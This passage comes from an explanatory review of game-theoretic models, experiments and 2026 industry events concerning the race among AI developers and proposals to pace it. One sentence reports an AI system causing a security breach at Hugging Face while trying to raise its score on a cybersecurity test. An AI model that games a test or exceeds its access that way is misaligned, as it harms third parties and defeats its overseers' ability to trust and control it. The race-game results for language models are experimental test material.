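In general, let *g* be the speed of safety progress, where racing has speed 1. Let α be how much each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β how much each unit of its rival's capability lowers them. With a constant risk, the two cutoffs are

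(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α

The example uses *g* = 0.5, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. If the risk grows as the leading firm moves further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing equally unattractive.

A risk that is low by this standard could still alarm everyone else. In the example, two firms facing a 9% yearly chance of disaster would race because they weigh it only against their own profits. They would pace more readily if they also cared about society's losses. Faster safety progress also helps. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk rises steadily with distance from the threshold, firms could still race even if safety advances almost as fast as they can.

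Whether firms slow down also depends on when they try. A pause doesn't remove the danger from existing systems, so firms far above the threshold would earn less and remain at risk for a long time. Beyond a certain distance, they would rather keep racing. Firms can also cooperate without being safe, because under some conditions in the middle range, two firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

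### Secret progress

A firm can respond to a rival speeding up only if it can see the rival's progress. AI companies develop and use their systems internally before releasing them, so in an extension of the paper's model, each firm's progress becomes visible only after a fixed delay. During that delay, a cheating firm can build a lead, which it keeps even if its rival then races forever.

When the risk of disaster is higher, pacing is possible even if firms can hide their progress for longer. Suppose the firms in the example value next year's profits about 26% less than this year's, before accounting for the risk of disaster. By the paper's formula, if the yearly risk is 12%, pacing is possible only if firms can hide their progress for no more than about six months. At a 20% risk, that limit rises to almost three years. Above 30%, secrecy doesn't matter, because a firm would pace even if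 its rival raced.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In the 2013 race model, teams were safest when they knew nothing about one another, because they chose their safety level only once and could use the information only to decide how many precautions to skip. Firms that can respond to one another can use it to catch and punish any that cheat.

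### How much faster do competing labs go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and coordinating. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs each devote a fixed share of their computing power to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers.

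The labs' computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each level of capability. This makes research hard to slow down. Cutting the labs' research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22. Safety knowledge also accumulates over time, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by almost two thirds. Delay therefore makes AI safer at each level, but it also means more months with systems that are still dangerous.

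A catastrophe at any of the three labs would wipe out what they all have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a prize for commercial leadership, worth half the industry's total value in the baseline. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. Each month a lab saves by speeding up is worth 0.25% to it because it gets its money sooner, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize improve, for a total of 2.75%. If the lab's speed causes a catastrophe, two thirds of the loss falls on the other labs, an effect called the hazard externality. Because the lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, it will accept a month's delay only if that delay cuts the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

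A common rule that sets one research share for all three labs would remove both distortions. No lab would lose its place by delaying a month, since all would wait together, and whoever set the share would take into account the danger to all of them. The delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the hazard by as little as 0.25%.

| Situation | Hazard cut needed to justify a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
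|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize for speed, but labs count all the danger they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, but labs count only a third of the danger | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share in that row.)

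The common rule, at 0.06% of computing power, is close to a pause on capability research. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best common share would be 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe 47%. These rules maximise the labs' combined payoff and leave out what the public would gain from AI or lose in a catastrophe, so a government might choose a different speed.

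### The prize or the danger to others?

How much of the extra risk comes from the prize for speed depends on whether we remove the prize before or after making the labs count all the danger they add. Removing the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction under the common rule. Making the labs count all the danger first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%.

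The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other. To give up any given gain from speed, including better odds of winning, a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger needs a cut in hazard three times as large as it would if it counted all of the danger. Removing either force alone achieves most of the slowdown, so neither can be singled out as the cause of the race.

The split also depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers that chance to about 4%. Removing the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if done first and 20% if done second, for an average of 44%. So when the danger is smaller, the hazard externality explains slightly more of the race on average than the prize does.

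These figures describe a hypothetical scenario and aren't estimates of the real danger. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan then assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, and adjusted the value of a lead until the labs in the model did so. The model therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter for labs to race that fast despite a 75% risk. It can't show that real labs race because of the prize.

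If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past a 50% research share, even without a winner-takes-all prize. Surveys of AI researchers have put the median risk at 5% to 10%, though Gan expects the risk in a full-speed takeoff to be higher than such general estimates. The race claim may therefore put too much weight on the prize, since executives who think a catastrophe is unlikely could hurry even if coming first brought no special reward.

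### One careful lab, more rivals, and open research

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Most of this fall comes from the careful lab no longer adding much danger of its own. Under the model's formula, the risk would be about 61% even if the other two had stayed at 50%.

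When one lab slows down a little, its rivals need not do the same, and they speed up slightly if the prize is small compared with what each lab would keep without winning it. A voluntary agreement on speed would be unstable, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

Adding labs makes the race faster. Two labs would use 11% of their computing power for research and face a 53% risk, while four or five would use 95%, the most they can after safety research, and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that, at any given research share, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with each lab up to five, the most Gan tests. Whether the public would be safer with fewer developers also depends on what those developers could do with their power.

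Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability discoveries, they would instead slow to the same pace as under the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so research would no longer improve any lab's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's work would also speed up its own arrival only a third as much as before, so a lab that counted a third of the danger would no longer give that danger too little weight relative to its own gain.

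This is a surprising argument for openness, but it depends on conditions that real labs don't meet. Even a short delay before publication would give the discoverer a lead, and labs would be tempted to keep their best ideas private. Foreign rivals could also use the findings. Gan averages the labs' research instead of adding it up, so sharing doesn't make the industry more productive in the model. In practice, labs that stopped duplicating one another's experiments might progress faster. The model's only danger is loss of control over AI, so the result doesn't cover criminals' use of what the labs published.

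### Does holding back prevent anything?

Two papers about competing states disagree on whether fear of catastrophe could stop a race. David Tan first released the more pessimistic one, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in December 2025. Two states are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence at a cost of *I*. With probability π it works as intended, and the state that deployed it gets a prize worth *V*, while the other gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. Their expected payoffs are

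Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The leader is better off than the follower by π*V* − *I*, however large the damage *D* from a catastrophe is. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of working (π), the prize is worth 5 (*V*) and deployment costs 1 (*I*). If a catastrophe does 20 in damage, the leader's expected payoff is −6 and the follower's is −8. If it does 200, the payoffs are −78 and −80. Deploying is better by 2 in both cases, although a state without a rival would deploy in neither. Tan calls the cases where states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because more deployments have an expected loss, while the advantage of going first stays the same.

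Believing that you are more careful than your rival makes this worse. Suppose each state thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of working but its rival's has only a 50% chance. The advantage of going first then rises from 2 to 4 if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20, and to 22 if it would mean a loss of 200. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore hurry the most, as long as they also think they are the safest developers. Tan gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of leaders who justify their speed this way.

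Roussel and colleagues (May 2026) reach the opposite conclusion, although a catastrophe in their model also harms both states equally. The states choose between racing, at a 15% risk, and pausing. Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but a paused state can still win, so it resembles slow, careful development more than a complete stop.

What the states do depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. If a safe victory is worth 1 and the states are equally capable, the paper's formulas give these thresholds for the cost of a catastrophe:

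| | A joint pause can last if the cost is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, fairly predictable race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, less predictable race | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, fairly predictable race | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, each will pause if it is confident that the other will, much as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Someone who thinks human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as a safe victory is good would pause in every row. A leader who privately expected a milder disaster, or thought the 15% figure much too high, might not.

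The papers reach different conclusions because holding back makes a catastrophe less likely in Roussel and colleagues' model but not in Tan's. With the numbers in the first row, if one of two equal states pauses while the other races, the pausing state still has an 18% chance of winning. That chance lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, and the risk falls to zero if both pause.

Each assumption suits a different stage of a race. Tan says he is describing an endgame, and he takes the rival's acceleration as given. Years before that point, safety research would have time to make a difference, and rivals would have time to respond to each other's restraint. Even then, Roussel and colleagues are probably too hopeful, since they assume that pausing removes all the danger.

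Whether openness helps also depends on the stage of the race. Early on, Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a leader who can see that the other side is far behind. Near the end, a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. He also recommends sharing the prize, so that coming second is less frightening. In the example where a catastrophe means a loss of 20, the loser would have to receive about 47% of the prize for the states to wait as long as their joint interest requires.

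### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June 2026. It said the leading labs would need to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't believe the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

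In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The same month, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's reaction to a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face, which an AI system had caused while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

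In a September essay, Amodei called for pacing the frontier. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh note. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of companies already ahead.

If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, as the Axios headline says, public support for pacing will not be enough to slow them down. In a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the first table of two firms, a company gains by racing even if it is certain that its rivals will be careful, so only enforcement can make everyone slow down. But the labs might instead be in the situation that Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", where each would slow down if it had proof that the others had. Executives would praise a joint slowdown in either case, so their statements can't show which game they are playing. Whether a company with such proof slowed down would be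 better evidence.

Some companies slowed down temporarily around the beginning of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not only ad hoc decisions. His demand matches the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm will hold back only if it can count on its rival's restraint and can tell when that restraint ends.

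The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, did not provide this. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check these controls, hire an independent auditor and create a board committee to oversee the results. The agreement is voluntary, though *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says it was described as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

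The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model. It could still make the race safer. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, since they have less to lose by speeding up safer research. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, the risk would be about 4%. The companies don't have to publish their audit results, so the audits may do little to reassure a rival that suspects secret progress.

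Anthropic gave up more in the autumn, when it put off the main training of its next model. The company revealed this on November 30 in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

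In the essay, Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. This belief favours restraint, and is close to Roussel and colleagues' assumption that a careful developer makes a catastrophe less likely. But it can equally support Tan's reason for hurrying if a developer thinks its rivals will choose badly.

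A profit-seeking firm that expected its rivals to keep racing would not usually volunteer for such a delay, so the delay is some evidence that Anthropic either fears a disaster a great deal or cares about more than profit. But the sacrifice may be small. Gan's formula gives a lab that arrived six weeks after two equal rivals about a 31% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three arrived together. The loss would be far greater if a lead of a few weeks decided the winner. The delay therefore doesn't show how Anthropic would behave if caution were likely to make it lose the race.

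The delay is also unlikely to slow the field much, since Anthropic's rivals were free to carry on. Anthropic had said in June that a pause would need the leading labs to take part, and Gan's results on lone restraint support this view. Better security and alignment could still make Anthropic's next model safer.

Amodei's legislative proposals go further than the delay. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Fudenberg and Koh recommend shortening the time in which a company can race in secret, and the evaluators could help do that. A legal speed limit would bind companies that don't trust one another. The limit would also benefit whichever company was ahead when it took effect, so an executive's support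 for it is weak evidence that they would accept losing.

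## How do people behave in experimental AI races?

The race models calculate what developers would do if they pursued their goals consistently, or copied whoever was succeeding. Fernández Domingos and Han instead paid volunteers to play a simple AI race. Their two main predictions, registered before they collected data, were that players would take fewer risks when the danger was greater and that people who like to gamble would take more risks. The results supported neither prediction. The more interesting findings come from patterns they looked for afterwards, which are weaker evidence because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance.

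### The rules of the race

Each volunteer ran an imaginary company and competed online against one other volunteer. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw what the other had chosen and who was ahead. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned up to 2.4 points each round, and unsafe development always earned them more.

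At the end of the race, the winner, but not the loser, could lose everything they had earned in it. The probability of this was the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development half the time under the 60% cap faced a 30% risk.

The table shows a player's expected points, calculated with the paper's formulas, for making the same choice in every round of an average race.

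| Cap on the risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With a 10% cap, unsafe development earns more points whatever the rival does. With the higher caps, a player does best by matching the rival, and both do much better if both choose safety. This looks like what Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, and because even the smallest lead won the whole prize, a single unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who made none. In a nine-round race with a 90% cap, that move carried a risk of only 10% and raised the player's expected total from 59 points to about 99, so even players who feared the danger had a reason to make it.

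### Danger made little difference

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, starting from the second round. Players chose unsafe development 56% of the time under both the 60% and 90% caps. Before the race, everyone picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but their choice did not predict how they raced.

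The researchers added the 10% cap after the first results failed to match their model. Players under this cap chose unsafe development 64% of the time. That is significantly more than under the higher caps in a simple comparison, but the difference is not significant in the main regressions. The researchers also ran the three versions at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players under the 10% cap and 23% of those under the 60% cap, so the cap may explain little of the extra risk-taking.

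In Fernández Domingos and Han's own model, when successful strategies spread strongly, nearly everyone is reckless at a 60% cap and nearly everyone is safe at 90%. Real players did not switch in this way, and the model fits their behavior only if it assumes that they chose with a lot of randomness.

### Copying, falling behind and first moves

The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their rival's previous move. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development after a rival's safe move would have had about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. People often behave this way in repeated games, and they need not enjoy risk to do so. Players were also more careful after a rival had been careful. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing relies on the same kind of response.

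The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much thinner, although that is the claim in the paper's title. When both players had just been safe, being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the regression left out players' first moves. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to make another. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate.

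People whose first move was unsafe tended to make more unsafe moves later. This link was also not statistically significant by the usual standard once the regression controlled for the rival's last move and the players' positions.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these patterns establishes a cause, because each choice depends on everything that both players have done before. The patterns also leave most behaviour unexplained. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the volunteers' choices from five facts, including both players' last moves and the gap between them. The rival's last move helped most, but the predictions were right only 54% of the time, averaged over safe and unsafe choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

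### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues mainly wanted to know how language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would play the same game. They tested seven models, each racing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, humans chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the humans at 54%, and the three Gemini models, made by Google, ranged from 73% to 83%.

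Individual models were also much more uniform than people. Pham and colleagues grouped similar races and found eleven common patterns of play. The human players showed all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Claude Opus 5 also reacted to danger far more strongly than people did. It chose unsafe development almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap, which is roughly the best strategy given the table of payoffs.

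A single sentence in the instructions could greatly change a model's behaviour. Pham and colleagues described the executive in charge of each company on a six-level scale, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let such a model set its pace would therefore be choosing how reckless to be when it wrote the instructions, and would be responsible for the result.

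It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test only to a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Most of the seven models in the main comparison were small versions too, so the results may be weak evidence about the most capable systems. Racing against a copy also makes mutual caution easier, because a model inclined to be careful meets a rival with the same inclination.

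### Does a winner-takes-all prize increase risk-taking?

In both studies of the AI race, the leader took the prize in every version, so neither can show whether a winner-takes-all prize makes people more reckless. Older experiments with gambling tournaments test this more directly. In Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, 280 Norwegian students each received 100 points in each of nine rounds and could bet any number of them on a lottery. They had a one in three chance of winning 2.5 times their bet, and otherwise lost it. Some students earned money for every point. The others competed in groups of three, and only the student with the most points in the group at the end won the prize of 600 kroner (over $100).

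The effect of the prize depended on how often students made decisions and saw results:

| | Paid for their own points | Winner takes all |
|---|---|---|
| **Every round** | Average bet of 49 | 60 |
| **Every three rounds** | 59 | 55 |

Competition raised risk-taking when students bet every round. When they bet every three rounds, competition did not raise risk-taking, and lowered it over the first six rounds. AI companies follow one another's releases and test scores closely, so their situation is probably more like betting every round. But the experiment does not show that winner-takes-all prizes generally make people reckless. It gives better evidence that falling behind does. In the tournament with decisions every round, students who were behind bet 68 points on average, while leaders bet 47.

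Betting could be a sensible way to win in that experiment, but the same researchers later designed a tournament in which it could only lower a student's chances. In *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), 192 students could bet up to 100 points on a lottery with a 20% chance of success, and the student with the most points won the round. A student who bet nothing while three rivals gambled would win whenever all three lost, which would happen 51% of the time.

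Most students bet anyway, and they bet more when the contest felt more competitive. The average bet was 18 points with two players and 37 with four. It was about 51 when the four players also heard the winner's point total after each round. High winning totals were followed by higher bets, presumably because students noticed the lucky gambler and not the losers. People who study successful technology companies may make the same mistake if they mostly hear about founders who took risks and succeeded.

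This supports part of the race claim, because competition led people to take risks that did not help them win. However, the winner took the whole prize in every version. Only the number of rivals and the news about winners varied, so the results do not show whether giving the winner a larger share leads people to take more risks.

Students learned to some extent. In the two-player version, the share who bet nothing rose from 35% in the first round to 75% in the fifteenth. *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) likewise found that excessive risk-taking fell with experience but did not disappear. People apparently learned more through trial and error than by understanding the contest, and developers of superintelligence may not get as many tries.

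In another experiment called *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) found that risk-taking between two contestants depends on the size of the leader's advantage and on whether their risky options tend to succeed or fail together. When the options do tend to succeed or fail together, a leader can stay ahead by making the same gamble as the follower. AI companies often bet on similar methods, so a leader may have less reason to play safe than the simple picture of cautious leaders and desperate followers suggests.

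### From volunteers to companies

The share of unsafe choices in these games is no guide to how often AI companies will skip safety precautions. The stakes were small, as in the experiments on power. An accident would have cost the volunteers only their own winnings, so they may have been less careful than an executive would be. But the heads of AI companies reached their positions partly by competing, and may be more willing to take risks than the average volunteer.

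The AI race game is also unrealistic in making it safer to lose, since only the winner could suffer a setback. Under the 90% cap, a player whose rival was always reckless could expect 7 points by keeping level. By playing safe once and then matching the rival, the player would stay half a step behind and finish an average race with about 17 points. Losing the race would not protect a company from a global catastrophe caused by its rival's AI, and the game leaves out this hazard externality entirely.

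Unlike the players, companies answer to regulators, customers and directors. This should reduce risk-taking if those people would notice and punish a reckless release, but a board will not necessarily restrain a company. Nieboer (2013), in *Risk taking in diverse groups*, found that groups who discussed a gamble face to face took significantly more risk than individuals did. Unlike a board, these groups were not overseeing anyone, but the result is a reason to check what directors are rewarded for before counting on their caution. Evidence from professionals is also mixed. Eriksen and Kvaløy note that studies of investment funds disagree on whether managers who are behind halfway through the year take more risk to catch up.

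The tendency to copy a rival seems to be the finding most likely to apply to companies, since it fits what people do in many other repeated games and AI companies watch one another closely. But the players saw every move their rival made, while a company can hide much of its progress. Rivals can't copy restraint they don't know about, which adds to Fudenberg and Koh's case for letting in outside evaluators.

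## Does leading in AI let one firm take everything?

In the AI race experiments, a player who finished half a step ahead took the whole prize. Real AI companies compete for several prizes. A company could win most of the money people spend on AI, a technical lead so large that no rival catches up, or unchecked power over society.

Winning one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Google has dominated web search for two decades, and the chipmaker TSMC has long led the world in advanced chips, but neither company governs a country. A president could also become a dictator with the world's second-best AI if the police and the army relied on it. Sales figures are therefore poor evidence of who will end up with power, even though they are good evidence about the market.

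### High costs and cheap copies

AI costs a lot to develop and little to copy. Tom Davidson argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that such costs favour a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several can. Suppose a good model costs $10 billion a year to develop, plus $20 a year for each customer served. Two companies with 100 million customers each would have to charge $120 a year per customer to break even, while one company with all 200 million would have to charge only $70.

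The advantage shrinks as the market grows. With a billion customers each, the two companies would need $30 per customer, while a single company with two billion would need $25. Davidson did not think that costs alone would necessarily reduce the industry to one developer. He also noted that the leading models are fairly similar. This makes it wasteful to have several, but also lets customers easily leave a company that raises its prices, as long as a rival survives.

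Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that one training run for a leading model costs about $1.5 billion. OpenAI takes in that much revenue in two weeks, although salaries, experiments and failed attempts add a lot to the cost. Several companies can afford to compete at this cost. Matsuoka expects it to reach $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, which fewer companies could afford.

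### OpenAI's lead in sales disappeared

A popular product can stay popular because people get used to it. The company can also study which answers disappoint its users, improve the model and attract more users. If these advantages were enough to hold a market, OpenAI should be hard to beat. ChatGPT made AI chatbots famous. In November 2026, OpenAI's finance chief said the company had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a report on the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*).

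But Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, now earns more. OpenAI's figures in the table come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Anthropic's come from a securities filing that Fortune reported in November.

| Revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | About $3.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |

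The comparison favours Anthropic, which counts sales through its partners in full. Axios reported in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be about $70 billion instead of $50 billion if OpenAI did the same. On that basis the two companies would be much closer, but OpenAI would still have gone from well ahead to somewhat behind in a year. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, largely because its newest model, GPT-6.2, had disappointed customers.

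A company that can lose its lead this quickly has not taken the market for good. Anthropic could lose its lead the same way. But switching may become harder as businesses give AI agents access to their email, files and accounts, because replacing an agent that does much of an office's work is more trouble than opening a different chatbot.

The leading companies are also still losing money. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, Landymore reports, and Anthropic's filing shows a loss of $567 million. Investors are paying for what they expect the companies to earn later. Anthropic sold a record $81.3 billion of shares when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. If investors start to back only the company in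 front, a temporary lead in sales could give that company a lasting advantage in raising money for chips.

### Who has the chips?

A rich leading firm might try to buy so much computing power that nobody else could train a competitive model. No company was close to this at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

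Having more chips did not keep OpenAI ahead in sales. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on renting computing power in both 2024 and 2025, yet its sales overtook OpenAI's in 2026.

The leaders' share is growing, though. Epoch illustrates this by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing power and that their share grows by a third each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than factories could make chips, and investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The industry would be very concentrated, but it would have two leaders rather than one.

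Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies. The companies they rent from are often competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic while selling its own Gemini models. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

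A company that rents computing power from its rivals would have trouble taking everything. Even if Anthropic won every customer, a large part of the money would go to Google and Amazon, which could raise the rent or keep the chips for themselves. Google may be better placed than either start-up to turn a technical lead into a monopoly, since it owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

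Newcomers have a harder problem. Matsuoka measures chips' work by the data they move through memory. A company that bought chips in 2026 had to earn about 17 cents per petabyte moved to cover its costs, while a company with older, paid-off chips could do the same work for about 5 cents. At a price of 10 cents, the established company would profit and the newcomer would lose money. Matsuoka expects this advantage to pass among the established companies as each pays off its chips, but never to reach newcomers. If he is right, the industry will continue to have a small number of companies, but more than one.

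### Yesterday's best model, almost for free

Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run or modify, may be the strongest evidence against a single winner in the market. The best ones are Chinese. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on a general index of capability. An earlier analysis using Epoch AI's index had put the gap at three months, so the open models had kept pace without narrowing the gap.

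Open-weight models are further behind on some dangerous skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best ones six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. In the summer, British government testers estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All of these comparisons may understate the leaders' advantage, because they cannot include models that companies have built but not released.

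A few months' delay matters little to a customer who wants routine programming done cheaply. Matsuoka says GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matches the leading closed models on long coding tasks at about a sixth of the price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.2's successor and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic's sales grow rapidly. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work, despite the sensation it caused in January 2025.

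Imitating a leading model also costs far less than developing one. One method is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Matsuoka expects that by 2030 a developer starting from an open model will be able to match the previous generation of leading models for about $5 million, thousands of times less than the leader will spend on the next.

He compares the likely result to the car industry, where a few customers pay a great deal for the best and everyone else buys something good enough. A leader in such a market would earn a lot from banks, laboratories and armies, and little from most other customers. Matsuoka's two most likely scenarios, which he gives a 25% chance each, are that a few owners of computing power dominate and that cheap models cause a crash.

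The imitators train on the outputs of the leaders' best models, which they couldn't do if the leaders stopped selling access. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which would make it hard for them to take the lead on their own. Open models make a monopoly on old capabilities unlikely, but one company could still be the only one with a new capability.

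### When a lead compounds

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI, could make the newest capabilities much more important. Davidson thinks the first company to automate its research could quickly get much further ahead, even if it started with only a slight lead. There might then be a year when only one company had the best AI.

Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another, with progress measured in months of work at today's pace. If both keep that pace, the lead stays at six months. Now suppose a lab's research runs at twice today's pace once its AI reaches 12 months of progress, four times at 24 months and eight times at 48.

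| Months from now | Constant pace: leader and follower | Gap | Rising pace: leader and follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
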